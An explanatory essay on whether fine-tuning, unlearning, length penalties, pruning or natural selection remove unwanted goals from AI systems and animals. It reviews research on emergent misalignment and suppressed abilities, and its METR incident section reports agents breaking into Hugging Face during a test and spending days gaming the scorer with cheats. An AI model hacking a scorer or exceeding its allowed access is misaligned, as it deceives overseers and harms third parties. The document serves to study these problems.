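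The subject of the training data also mattered. Even full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned in about 22 percent of its answers. In a smaller model, Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent this by pushing the network's internal activity away from the misaligned disposition during training. Misalignment rose from 24 to 50 percent, apparently because gradient descent compensated for the push. An intervention against a disposition can therefore strengthen it if the disposition helps reduce the loss.

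### A disposition that was already there

Pretraining may explain why a broad disposition needs so little change to the weights. Nadaf had a chat model process identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the resulting differences in the model's activity were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent. But the blocking also prevented the model from learning the bad advice, so it didn't separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. Nadaf studied only one model, with 14 billion parameters, and insecure code caused no more misaligned answers in it than the same code presented as teaching material.

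In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar patterns and found many stories about villains and domination. A network that has learned to predict such stories already represents villains, so fine-tuning may only have to make it more likely to answer like a villain. Carlsmith's estimate for schemers also relied on the idea that pointing to a concept the network already has takes very few parameters.

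Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how similarly the original model represented each test question and the training examples. Models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Instructing a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

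Both sides accept that the outcome depends on what the network represented before fine-tuning. The weight change needed to learn a given disposition can therefore differ between networks. A model pretrained on different text might need a larger weight change to learn the same broad misalignment.

### Abilities that fine-tuning covers up

Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem to disappear. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small network mainly to count the letter *a* in strings of letters, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred once more than *a*, so the network could keep counting *a* and add one. The researchers call a small addition like this a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored much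 of the network's ability to count *a* and damaged its ability to count *b*. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying ability more.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write short stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. Before retraining, one fine-tuned model put twists in 12 percent of its stories, the same share as a model whose pretraining had included no stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the first model put twists in 56 percent of its stories and the second in 31 percent. The first model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists.

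The same thing happens when developers try to make a model forget dangerous or private information, which is called *unlearning*. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested several common methods and found that models recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge when researchers trained them on a small part of it. In most models, some knowledge returned even after training on unrelated, harmless examples. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a suppressed secret came back after one to three training steps on the secret itself. That training also teaches the secret again, so fast recovery alone is weak evidence that the secret had survived. But a simple classifier could detect a trace of the secret in the edited network's internal activity before any retraining.

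These findings are what one would expect if fine-tuning does not penalise unused mechanisms. At typical settings, weight decay is too slow to shrink an unused weight much during a short fine-tuning run. The studies concern abilities and knowledge, not motives. A motive covered up by fine-tuning might persist in the same way, and some behaviours that researchers deliberately implanted survive later training.

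Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a network's starting weights can affect what it retains after training. They trained one network with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only network's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both networks on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network.

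The two copies behaved alike and went through the same kind of training, but only the one that started from the old weights still had most of what it needed for Korean. Under the conditions set out at the start, training did not penalize keeping Korean, so there was no pressure to remove it. The new network never had what it needed for Korean, and it could copy the English outputs without developing it. It would probably fail to acquire a hidden goal for the same reason, as long as the goal never affected those outputs. Lee and colleagues found that damaging the old weights with random noise before distillation gave intermediate results, and more damage generally made the forgotten ability harder to restore.

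Recently trained behaviour may be much easier to lose. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that fine-tuned models quickly move back toward their pretraining behaviour when trained on a little contrary data. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, and predicts that further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier data set in inverse proportion to the set's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as fine-tuning, the fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

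The theory also predicts that stronger fine-tuning leads to a faster reversal. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes supporting experiments by the same group, in which models trained on more positive examples did better at first but then deteriorated faster when trained on negative ones. The derivation assumes that a model fits all its data sets jointly, which only roughly describes training in stages. But if the derivation is approximately right, how long a behaviour lasts depends more on how much data supported it than on how many resources it uses.

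### Charging for written reasoning

Considering an extra goal can lengthen a model's written reasoning, and developers now often penalise long reasoning to save computing time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) applies a discount that works like a small penalty on each token. If each token multiplied the final reward by 0.9999, to take an invented figure, a thousand unnecessary tokens would reduce the reward by 9.5 percent, but twenty tokens spent on an irrelevant goal would reduce it by only 0.2 percent. Training would therefore act against the long digression much sooner than the short one.

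Training can remove much of a model's written reasoning without reducing its accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues found that their penalty shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) tested penalties of different strengths on two models. Token use fell by up to 50 percent with accuracy unchanged from the start of reinforcement learning, and weaker penalties saved fewer tokens but improved accuracy. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) uses a simple penalty that cuts off answers that run too long. Output fell by more than 70 percent, and accuracy was higher than with earlier methods for shortening answers. The researchers attribute the accuracy losses in previous work to poor training methods, not to the simplicity of the penalty.

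A length penalty can also remove reasoning that the model needs. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), some developers limit the reward for short answers early in training to prevent a "length collapse". Others penalise length less on difficult questions, or adjust the penalty according to the model's accuracy. These adjustments protect reasoning that helps with the task, but an extra goal that used tokens without improving accuracy would still be penalised.

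Token counts and accuracy can't show whether a model's goals changed. A model might stop mentioning a goal in its reasoning and still act on it, because it does a lot of computation without writing it down. It might also have written about considerations that never affected its answers. To find out, researchers would need to compare the model's choices before and after the penalty on tasks where its goals conflict.

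There is some evidence that shortening a model's reasoning can change its behaviour. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found declines in trustworthiness after models' reasoning was compressed, and suggests two possible explanations. Retraining may have overwritten parts of the network that produced safe answers, or the models may have lost the room to reconsider harmful ones. The study tests neither explanation. If the second is correct, a penalty on tokens can remove a model's caution without removing its inclination to give harmful answers.

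### Making the network smaller

Pruning, which removes parameters, and quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, both directly reduce a network's size. Developers usually apply them after most training has finished, so the remaining network may have little opportunity to reorganise.

Rarely used abilities seem especially vulnerable. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reviews studies in which performance fell disproportionately on rare examples, and also fell on tasks that require a lot of knowledge and in less common languages. A goal that seldom affects behaviour could disappear for the same reason, even if it is useful in emergencies. What pruning removes also depends on the method. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) found that pruning generally made models less trustworthy, especially when it had to delete parameters in a rigid pattern. One model lost nearly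 10 percent in robustness.

Average scores can hide large changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites research in which quantization changed 5 to 13.6 percent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. In another study it cites, up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, and answers that the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change. This looks more like noise changing close decisions than the removal of a particular motive. A researcher who saw an unwanted preference disappear after quantization would need to check whether other preferences had appeared in its place.

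### Preferences that nobody assigned

Researchers have also looked for extra goals in finished models. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a numerical value to each outcome. Larger, more capable models chose more consistently. Some of the choices implied values that developers are unlikely to have chosen, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on their country.

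More consistent choices in more capable models don't show that training adds goals, since an agent with a single goal would also choose consistently. Critics object that a model forced to choose must express a preference even if it is indifferent, and that its choices can change with the wording or order of the options. Even a stable answer to a questionnaire may not predict what the model would do as an agent.

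In the same year, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading task and exposed them to competing objectives over long periods. All the models strayed from the assigned goal to some extent, though the best one kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the most difficult setting. Straying correlated with a growing tendency to imitate patterns in the accumulated text. The goal a model acted on changed with the text in its context while its parameters stayed fixed, so neither gradient descent nor weight decay could have added or removed a goal.

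In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, their main finding on motive was that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as the report that the agents put days of effort into getting the scorer to accept cheats.

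A test normally doesn't change an agent's parameters, so a high score there earns no training reward. An agent that attends to the score and neglects the task is therefore not necessarily the pure optimiser predicted by drift toward pure optimisation. It might look like one because agents like these go through extensive reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scoring. If the agents valued the score for itself, the score was a proxy goal that had followed reward closely in training. They may instead have valued it only as a means of completing the test they had been given.

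The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of their motives. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. We can't tell from the incident whether reinforcement learning had weakened the agents' other goals, because an agent can pursue one goal intently and still have others. The behaviour's cause in training remains unknown, and in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks whether investigators can trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

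Even a clear trend across many models would not isolate the effect of penalizing resource use. Suppose a company's new model makes fewer jokes than its predecessor. The company may have increased the training penalty on tokens, which would discourage jokes that lengthen a response. But it may also have used less humorous text, asked its raters to prefer serious answers, or rejected an earlier version because customers complained about it. Developers often change the data, the reward and the penalties together, so comparing the two models can't separate their effects. The company could measure the effect of the token penalty by training several copies from the same starting point, with the same data and rewards but different token penalties, and comparing how often they joke when a joke takes no extra tokens.

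## How the way desires are built sets their cost

The resources a goal uses can be a poor guide to what selection or training would gain by removing it, because other abilities may need the same resources. A language model that lost its fondness for jokes would still need most of what it uses to make them. Writing a decent letter, for example, also takes knowledge of what people find surprising and which remarks suit which company. Losing the fondness would free only the parts of the network used for nothing else. The same is true of an animal's drives.

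### What removal saves

Suppose an agent pursues the core objective with 800 units of machinery, such as nerve cells or parameters. An extra goal uses 300 units, but 200 of these also serve the core objective. Removing the extra goal therefore saves 100 units, a third of what it uses.

Whether a goal's circuit has other uses can decide whether selection removes the goal. By the earlier estimate, a circuit that takes up one ten-thousandth of a human brain uses about 20 parts in a million of the body's energy. In a species whose brains use the same share of energy and whose effective population size is 50,000, the threshold for selection is 10 parts in a million. Selection could therefore act against the circuit if nothing else used it. If two-thirds of the circuit had other uses, removing the rest would save less than 7 parts in a million, and chance would mostly decide whether it stayed.

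Extra goals can also share machinery with each other. Suppose two of them use 300 units each, 200 of which they share, and the core objective uses none of these units. Removing either goal saves 100 units, but removing both saves 400. Mutations usually arise one at a time, so selection usually acts on the 100-unit saving first. If one goal disappears anyway, removing the other saves its full 300 units.

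Sharing lowers only the holding cost. A detour takes just as long whether or not the circuits behind it have other uses.

| Design | Total machinery | Saved by removing an extra goal | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate module | 1,100 units | 300 units | The core goal, undamaged |
| Shared machinery | 900 units | 100 units | The core goal, if the change spares the shared parts |
| Overall goal made up of the parts' desires | 900 units, in nine drives of 100 | 100 units per drive | A different overall goal, and none after the last drive goes |

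The last design is the hardest to fit into the argument from resource costs. An animal of this kind has drives for food, water, warmth, mates and so on, but no desire for descendants. It reproduces because these drives together usually lead to young. By the definitions used here, all its drives are extra goals, but removing them all would leave an animal that wants nothing rather than a pure optimiser. A desire for descendants would have to evolve before the other drives could safely be lost.

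A system can also move between these designs, as evolved networks did when a penalty on connections made them more modular.

### Why evolution built many drives

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that evolution never gave animals a single desire for reproductive success, which would have covered all their other desires, because ancestral brains couldn't represent reproductive success or work out how a meal would affect it. Even biologists arrived at the modern concept only in the last century. The concept concerns genetic variation within a population, which is why your sister counts as half related to you although a chimpanzee shares 95 percent of your genes. But genes can build a brain that finds fat rewarding, and the brain then only has to learn where to get more.

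When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what their brains already found rewarding. Yudkowsky thinks this took a far smaller change than rebuilding their motives would have. A human engineer might have replaced all the drives with a desire for descendants and a list of facts about what leads to them. That animal would eat without feeling hunger, because it would know that starving animals leave no young. Evolution can't redesign a brain all at once, because every animal along the way has to survive and reproduce.

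Suppose ten drives use 100 units each, and a desire for descendants, including the inborn knowledge it needs, would use 600 units. Replacing the drives with that desire would save 400 units. But an animal partway through the change would have all ten drives plus part of the new system, using up to 1,600 units, and the new part might bring no benefit until it was nearly complete. Selection would act against the early steps even though the last one would save a lot.

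This argument is about which variants selection can reach, so it would hold even if drives used many resources. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce people who want only to reproduce. He gives no estimate to support this, and his illustration comes from a science fiction novel.

### Motives learned from reward

Yudkowsky's account concerns what the genes build, but many human motives form during a person's life. Quintin Pope, who with Nora Belrose rejected the picture of goals as separate parts, developed *shard theory* with Alex Turner to explain how these motives form. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the theory as treating human values as influences on decisions that reward has formed and particular contexts activate. Pope and Turner call these influences *shards*. When a friend smiles at your joke, the brain's reward system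 responds and strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as the decision to tell the joke or to meet the friend. After enough such occasions, the prospect of seeing friends motivates you by itself.

A shard formed by drinking juice inclines a person toward plans that lead to juice, mainly when something brings juice to mind. It competes with other shards, which may incline the person against those plans. The person has no master list of values that ranks the shards.

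On this theory, removing a single learned motive would probably save very little, because the concepts it relies on have other uses, as in Carlsmith's estimate for honesty. Natural selection also cannot directly change the connections that turn those concepts into a motive, because each person learns them for themselves. A mutation that weakened the wish to see friends by making smiles less rewarding might also weaken the wish to please a teacher or comfort a child.

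Pope and Turner argue that genes can't attach a motive directly to a learned concept such as death, because the concept doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. Critics point out that many attitudes, including political ones, are partly heritable. Turner replies that genes can influence how a brain learns without encoding what it comes to value. Other critics say that most of what is true in the theory was already familiar from earlier work on the brain. That objection concerns the theory's originality and, if anything, makes the basic picture more credible.

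### The company and the club

*Desire homuncularism* goes further and claims that complex desires about the world must consist of simpler desires in a system's parts. It draws on late work by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Its main example compares a volunteer club with a typical company. The club's aims are a compromise between its members' motives, so they change when a member joins or leaves, whereas the company still aims for profit after replacing an employee.

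Suppose two of a walking club's six members mainly want to see birds. If those two leave, the club saves two seats in the minibus and starts going to different places. If everyone leaves, no club remains that still wants to go for walks. A company, by contrast, can close its bird-watching department and carry on.

The comparison also suggests that distributed desires are harder to satisfy falsely. Someone could falsely satisfy a company's desire for profit by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but would have to deceive each club member about something different. If a trick has a 20 percent chance of fooling each of six members, and the chances are independent, it fools all six about once in 16,000 attempts. But if all six rely on the same newsletter, one false newsletter may be enough. An animal's drives aren't fully independent either, because addictive drugs act on reward circuits that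 also help animals learn about food, sex and company.

*Desire homuncularism* also claims that only systems built from caring parts really care about anything, which would exclude AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This claim is far more contentious than the comparison with the club, but the conclusions about removal don't depend on it. If a system's overall goal is a compromise between its parts, removing any part removes some of that goal, whether or not we say the system cares about it.

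### When one drive misleads

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, argue that having many drives protects an animal when one of them stops tracking reproductive success. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating. Other brain regions learn more flexible goals, and the striatum, which helps select actions, selects between them. Each goal is an imperfect guide to fitness, and a balance of goals guides behaviour better than a single dominant one. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues give addiction and rumination as examples of getting stuck on one goal.

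A simple calculation shows why having several drives could be worth the resources they use. Suppose a drive goes badly wrong in one animal out of 50, perhaps because it finds a delicious plant that is slightly poisonous. An animal with no other drive keeps eating and leaves no young. An animal whose other drives eventually make it stop leaves half as many young as usual. The other drives then raise average reproduction by about 1 percent, which is 500 times the 20 parts in a million that a small circuit might use. If every animal in the population found the plant in the same season, those with a single drive would die out.

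The protection works only if the drives go wrong at different times. Tastes for sugar and fat, for example, would both mislead someone in a cake shop. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues support their view with examples ranging from genes to human groups, but don't test it directly on drives. The argument applies only to drives that usefully check others, so it gives no reason to expect a useless goal to survive. An animal that could represent fitness accurately might not need the protection, but it would have to do much more thinking to judge each plan.

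Separate circuits should be fairly easy to lose one at a time. A mutation that disabled thirst could leave hunger intact, but the animal would soon die. Such drives persist because they are useful, even if they would be easy to remove. Animals seem to combine the designs in the table, with fairly separate circuits for some basic drives and much shared machinery for learning and for choosing between drives.

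### Goals inside a maze-solving network

Researchers can look for similar arrangements inside trained networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

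The agent's choice was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two routes. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting cheese. One of the three distances was the straight line from the point of choice to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. Cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent more than its walking distance would suggest. This resembles the context-dependent motives of shard theory, though Turner worked on both the study and the theory.

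The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with numbers from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the point of choice in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels could draw the agent to a spot the researchers chose, although this didn't work everywhere.

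The 11 channels make up about 9 percent of the 128 in that layer, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how much of the layer the goal of reaching cheese uses. The 11 percent figure suggests that these channels also have some influence unrelated to where the cheese is. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so other circuits must also respond to cheese. Deleting the channels might therefore damage something else and still leave part of the goal in place. The study didn't measure how much smaller the network could be without the goal.

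Such redundancy could slow the removal of a goal in training. If the agent still seeks cheese after one channel weakens, the reward hardly changes, so it provides little gradient to weaken that channel further. Weight decay would still act on every channel, but it would also affect the channels' other functions.

More recent work suggests that language models represent goals in a similarly diffuse way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used classifiers to read a map of a grid world from a language model's internal activity. Linear classifiers were only 39.1 percent accurate. More flexible ones recovered between 83 and 99 percent of goal positions, though they often also marked neighbouring squares. Even on 15-by-15 grids, the best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal. These results show that the model represents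 where the goal is. It would need that information even to avoid the goal, so the results don't locate whatever makes the model go there.

Some agents receive their goal as a separate input, which should make the goal's contribution easier to isolate. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gave such agents an exact code for either their own position in a maze or the position they should reach. Agents given the code for their own position had a success rate 39.6 percentage points higher than agents given it for the goal. With another training method, the code for the agent's own position raised success from 80.8 to 89.9 percent, while a better code for the goal made no clear difference. At least in these tasks, the hard part was knowing where the agent was, which an agent needs to know whatever its goal. This suggests that much of the machinery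 an agent uses to pursue a goal would remain useful if the goal changed.

### Planning and habit

An engineer could make goals easy to remove by keeping them separate from everything else. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge describes an agent with a model of the world, a planner and a reward function. Its designer could replace any of these parts separately. The planner predicts what each action would lead to, the reward function ranks the results, and the agent picks the best. A new reward function gives the agent a new goal without affecting its abilities.

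The drawback is that the agent has to make a new plan at every step. Most trained agents avoid this by learning directly which actions work well, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. This takes less computation, but habits learned for one reward may be useless for another. The agent may also learn nothing about parts of the world that didn't affect its reward.

Suppose planning takes 1,000 steps of computation per decision, a habit takes 10, and learning the habit takes a million. Learning the habit saves computation overall after about 1,010 decisions. If the goal changes every 500 decisions, planning takes less computation. An agent that does one job for years should therefore rely mostly on habits. Pressure to save computation will tend to tie such an agent's goals to its skills, which makes extra goals harder to remove, even though the same pressure is supposed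 to remove them.

Storage works differently. Suppose a planner takes 1,000 units plus 10 for each goal, while habits take 150 units for each goal and share nothing. With one goal, the planner needs 1,010 units and habits need 150. With eight goals, the planner needs 1,080 and habits need 1,200. In this example, a goal is easier to remove from the planner, but there is less reason to remove it because doing so saves only 10 units. Removing a goal from the habits saves 150, and would save less if the habits overlapped.

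Commenters objected to Millidge's title because the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes the same point, citing a theoretical design that can care only about its own sensory data. Millidge accepted that he needed another word and suggested "well-factoredness". This change doesn't affect his argument about computation. Another commenter noted that language models seem to be a partial exception, since they can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have. A user can often give a model a new goal in one sentence, without the model needing new habits.

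### Where a goal ends

AI researcher Jessica Taylor's *obliqueness thesis* holds that agents tend to have parts that are neither pure values, which greater intelligence doesn't affect, nor pure beliefs, which converge as intelligence grows. She rejects both the view that goals are independent of intelligence and the view that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals.

One of her arguments concerns how beliefs and values combine. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest total of

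P(w) × U(a, w)

over all possible situations w, where P is the probability of the situation and U is how much the agent values the result of action a there. Suppose one agent gives rain and sunshine a probability of 1/2 each. Another gives rain a probability of 2/3 but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. The second agent's weight for rain is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and its weight for sunshine is also 1/3. Like the first agent, it gives the two equal weight, so they always make the same choices. Nobody could tell from those choices whether the second agent had unusual beliefs or unusual values.

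If the boundary between goals and beliefs is partly arbitrary, then any count of the mechanisms that belong to a goal is partly arbitrary too. The resources saved by removing a goal are easier to define. A researcher can specify the behaviour that should disappear, find the smallest change that eliminates it, and compare the whole system's resource use before and after. The researcher must still decide which other behaviour has to stay the same.

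Taylor also argues that values take less to specify when they reuse parts of the mind that holds them. A mind that constantly looks for mathematical structures could come to value them with very little extra machinery, while a new system that didn't think that way would need far more. The resources needed to hold a goal therefore depend on the mind as well as the goal. Taylor presents her arguments as intuitive, not rigorous, and they don't establish how often minds reuse machinery like this.

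The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that values can lie in how an agent divides up the possibilities it considers, as well as in its brain's explicit estimates of how good actions and outcomes are. A keen birdwatcher, for example, may see six kinds of warbler where other people see small brown birds. If she lost interest in warblers, she might still tell them apart, and an observer would find it hard to say whether part of the old interest remained.

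### Goals outside the network

Many current AI agents have a boundary of sorts, because engineers build them in two parts. A typical agent combines a language model with ordinary software that gives it instructions, runs its tools, stores its memory and decides when it should stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this design with brains, in which newer circuits usually adjust older ones without replacing them. It calls the boundary between an agent's two parts the *Cartesian cut*, after Descartes' division between mind and body. *Decomposing Agency* similarly treats goals and the ability to act on them as things that separate components could supply, and humans as a special case that combines them.

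A goal that exists only in an agent's instructions is easy to remove. Suppose the instructions include 500 tokens about keeping its human colleagues entertained, and the model reads them at each of 40 steps. Deleting them means the model reads up to 20,000 fewer tokens per task, and its skills don't change. But any fondness for entertaining people that the model learned in training would remain.

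*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that more of this control will move into the model, because developers increasingly train agents on the results of whole tasks. A model trained this way can learn when to stop, which tools to use and how to recover from mistakes. The paper predicts that such agents will be more robust but harder to oversee. If goals also move into the model, removing one will involve retraining the model instead of editing text. However, developers could resist this change to keep control over their systems.

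### Conflict between goals

Conflict between goals can also waste resources. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why so many people expect advanced AI to have one permanent goal that directs all its abilities, which he calls a *wrapper*. Humans became vastly more capable than other apes without one. People's goals also change, as when they acquire a passion for mathematics or discover after having children that they care about something they couldn't have imagined before. An agent that already has a fixed goal will try to protect it, but this doesn't explain how evolution or gradient descent would produce such an agent.

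One answer to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* imagines a woman, Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice turns a switch on, and werewolf Alice turns it off. Both waste effort, so the stronger one may try to take control, or they may agree to merge into a single agent whose goals are a compromise between theirs. If each has 100 hours and spends 30 undoing the other's work, an agreement frees 60 hours in total.

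The agreement removes the conflict but keeps both sets of goals. The new Alice might want a tidy house and also want to run through the forest at night. Her choices would be consistent, and a single utility function could describe them, but she wouldn't be a pure optimiser. If one Alice took control by force, a single set of goals might survive, but not necessarily the set that selection rewarded.

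Conflict between drives can waste enough effort for selection to act on. If two drives clash 5 percent of the time and the animal wastes a tenth of its effort during those clashes, it loses 0.5 percent of its effort overall. If reproduction fell by the same percentage, the loss would be 100 times the threshold for selection in humans, which is 50 parts in a million. Losing one of the drives would solve the problem, but so would a better way of choosing between them, which is probably preferable when both drives are useful.

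The philosopher David Spurrett explains in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* why animals need a way to choose between actions. He imagines a creature like a Swiss Army knife, with one body part for drinking, another for eating and another for scratching its head. It would soon run out of room. Real animals use the same parts for many purposes, so they have to rank their possible actions, which requires a common currency when there are many kinds of reward. An animal that cared only about descendants would still have to decide whether to use its mouth for eating or drinking, so losing its other goals wouldn't remove the need for this machinery.

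The ranking doesn't require a stated final goal. Spurrett points to reinforcement learning programs that have no model of the world and learn which actions to prefer from the difference between expected and actual reward. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain appear to signal a similar difference. He warns that these programs often receive a ready-made description of their situation, which an animal would have to work out for itself.

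Other replies to nostalgebraist describe how several goals could last. If different parts of an AI system traded computing time in a kind of internal market, they might not need to agree on a single goal. An agent may even gain from adding a goal. For example, someone whose values are mostly rules such as "don't steal" may find them little help in choosing a charity and turn to utilitarianism, without letting it override those rules. But an opposing reply points out that a mind without a fixed goal could still seek power, since power is useful for most of the things it might want, so keeping many goals wouldn't by itself make AI systems safe.

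One critic suggests that people do have something close to a fixed goal of keeping their bodies within healthy limits. It is hard to talk anyone out of wanting food or shelter. Yet some people starve themselves to death for a cause, so even this drive doesn't control all the others.

An agent that could redesign itself would escape the limits that Yudkowsky describes. In the earlier example, it could replace ten drives with one goal and save 400 units without going through the intermediate stages. But it would judge the new design by the drives it already had. It might well make its goals consistent, as the two Alices did, but neither Alice would willingly give up everything she wanted.
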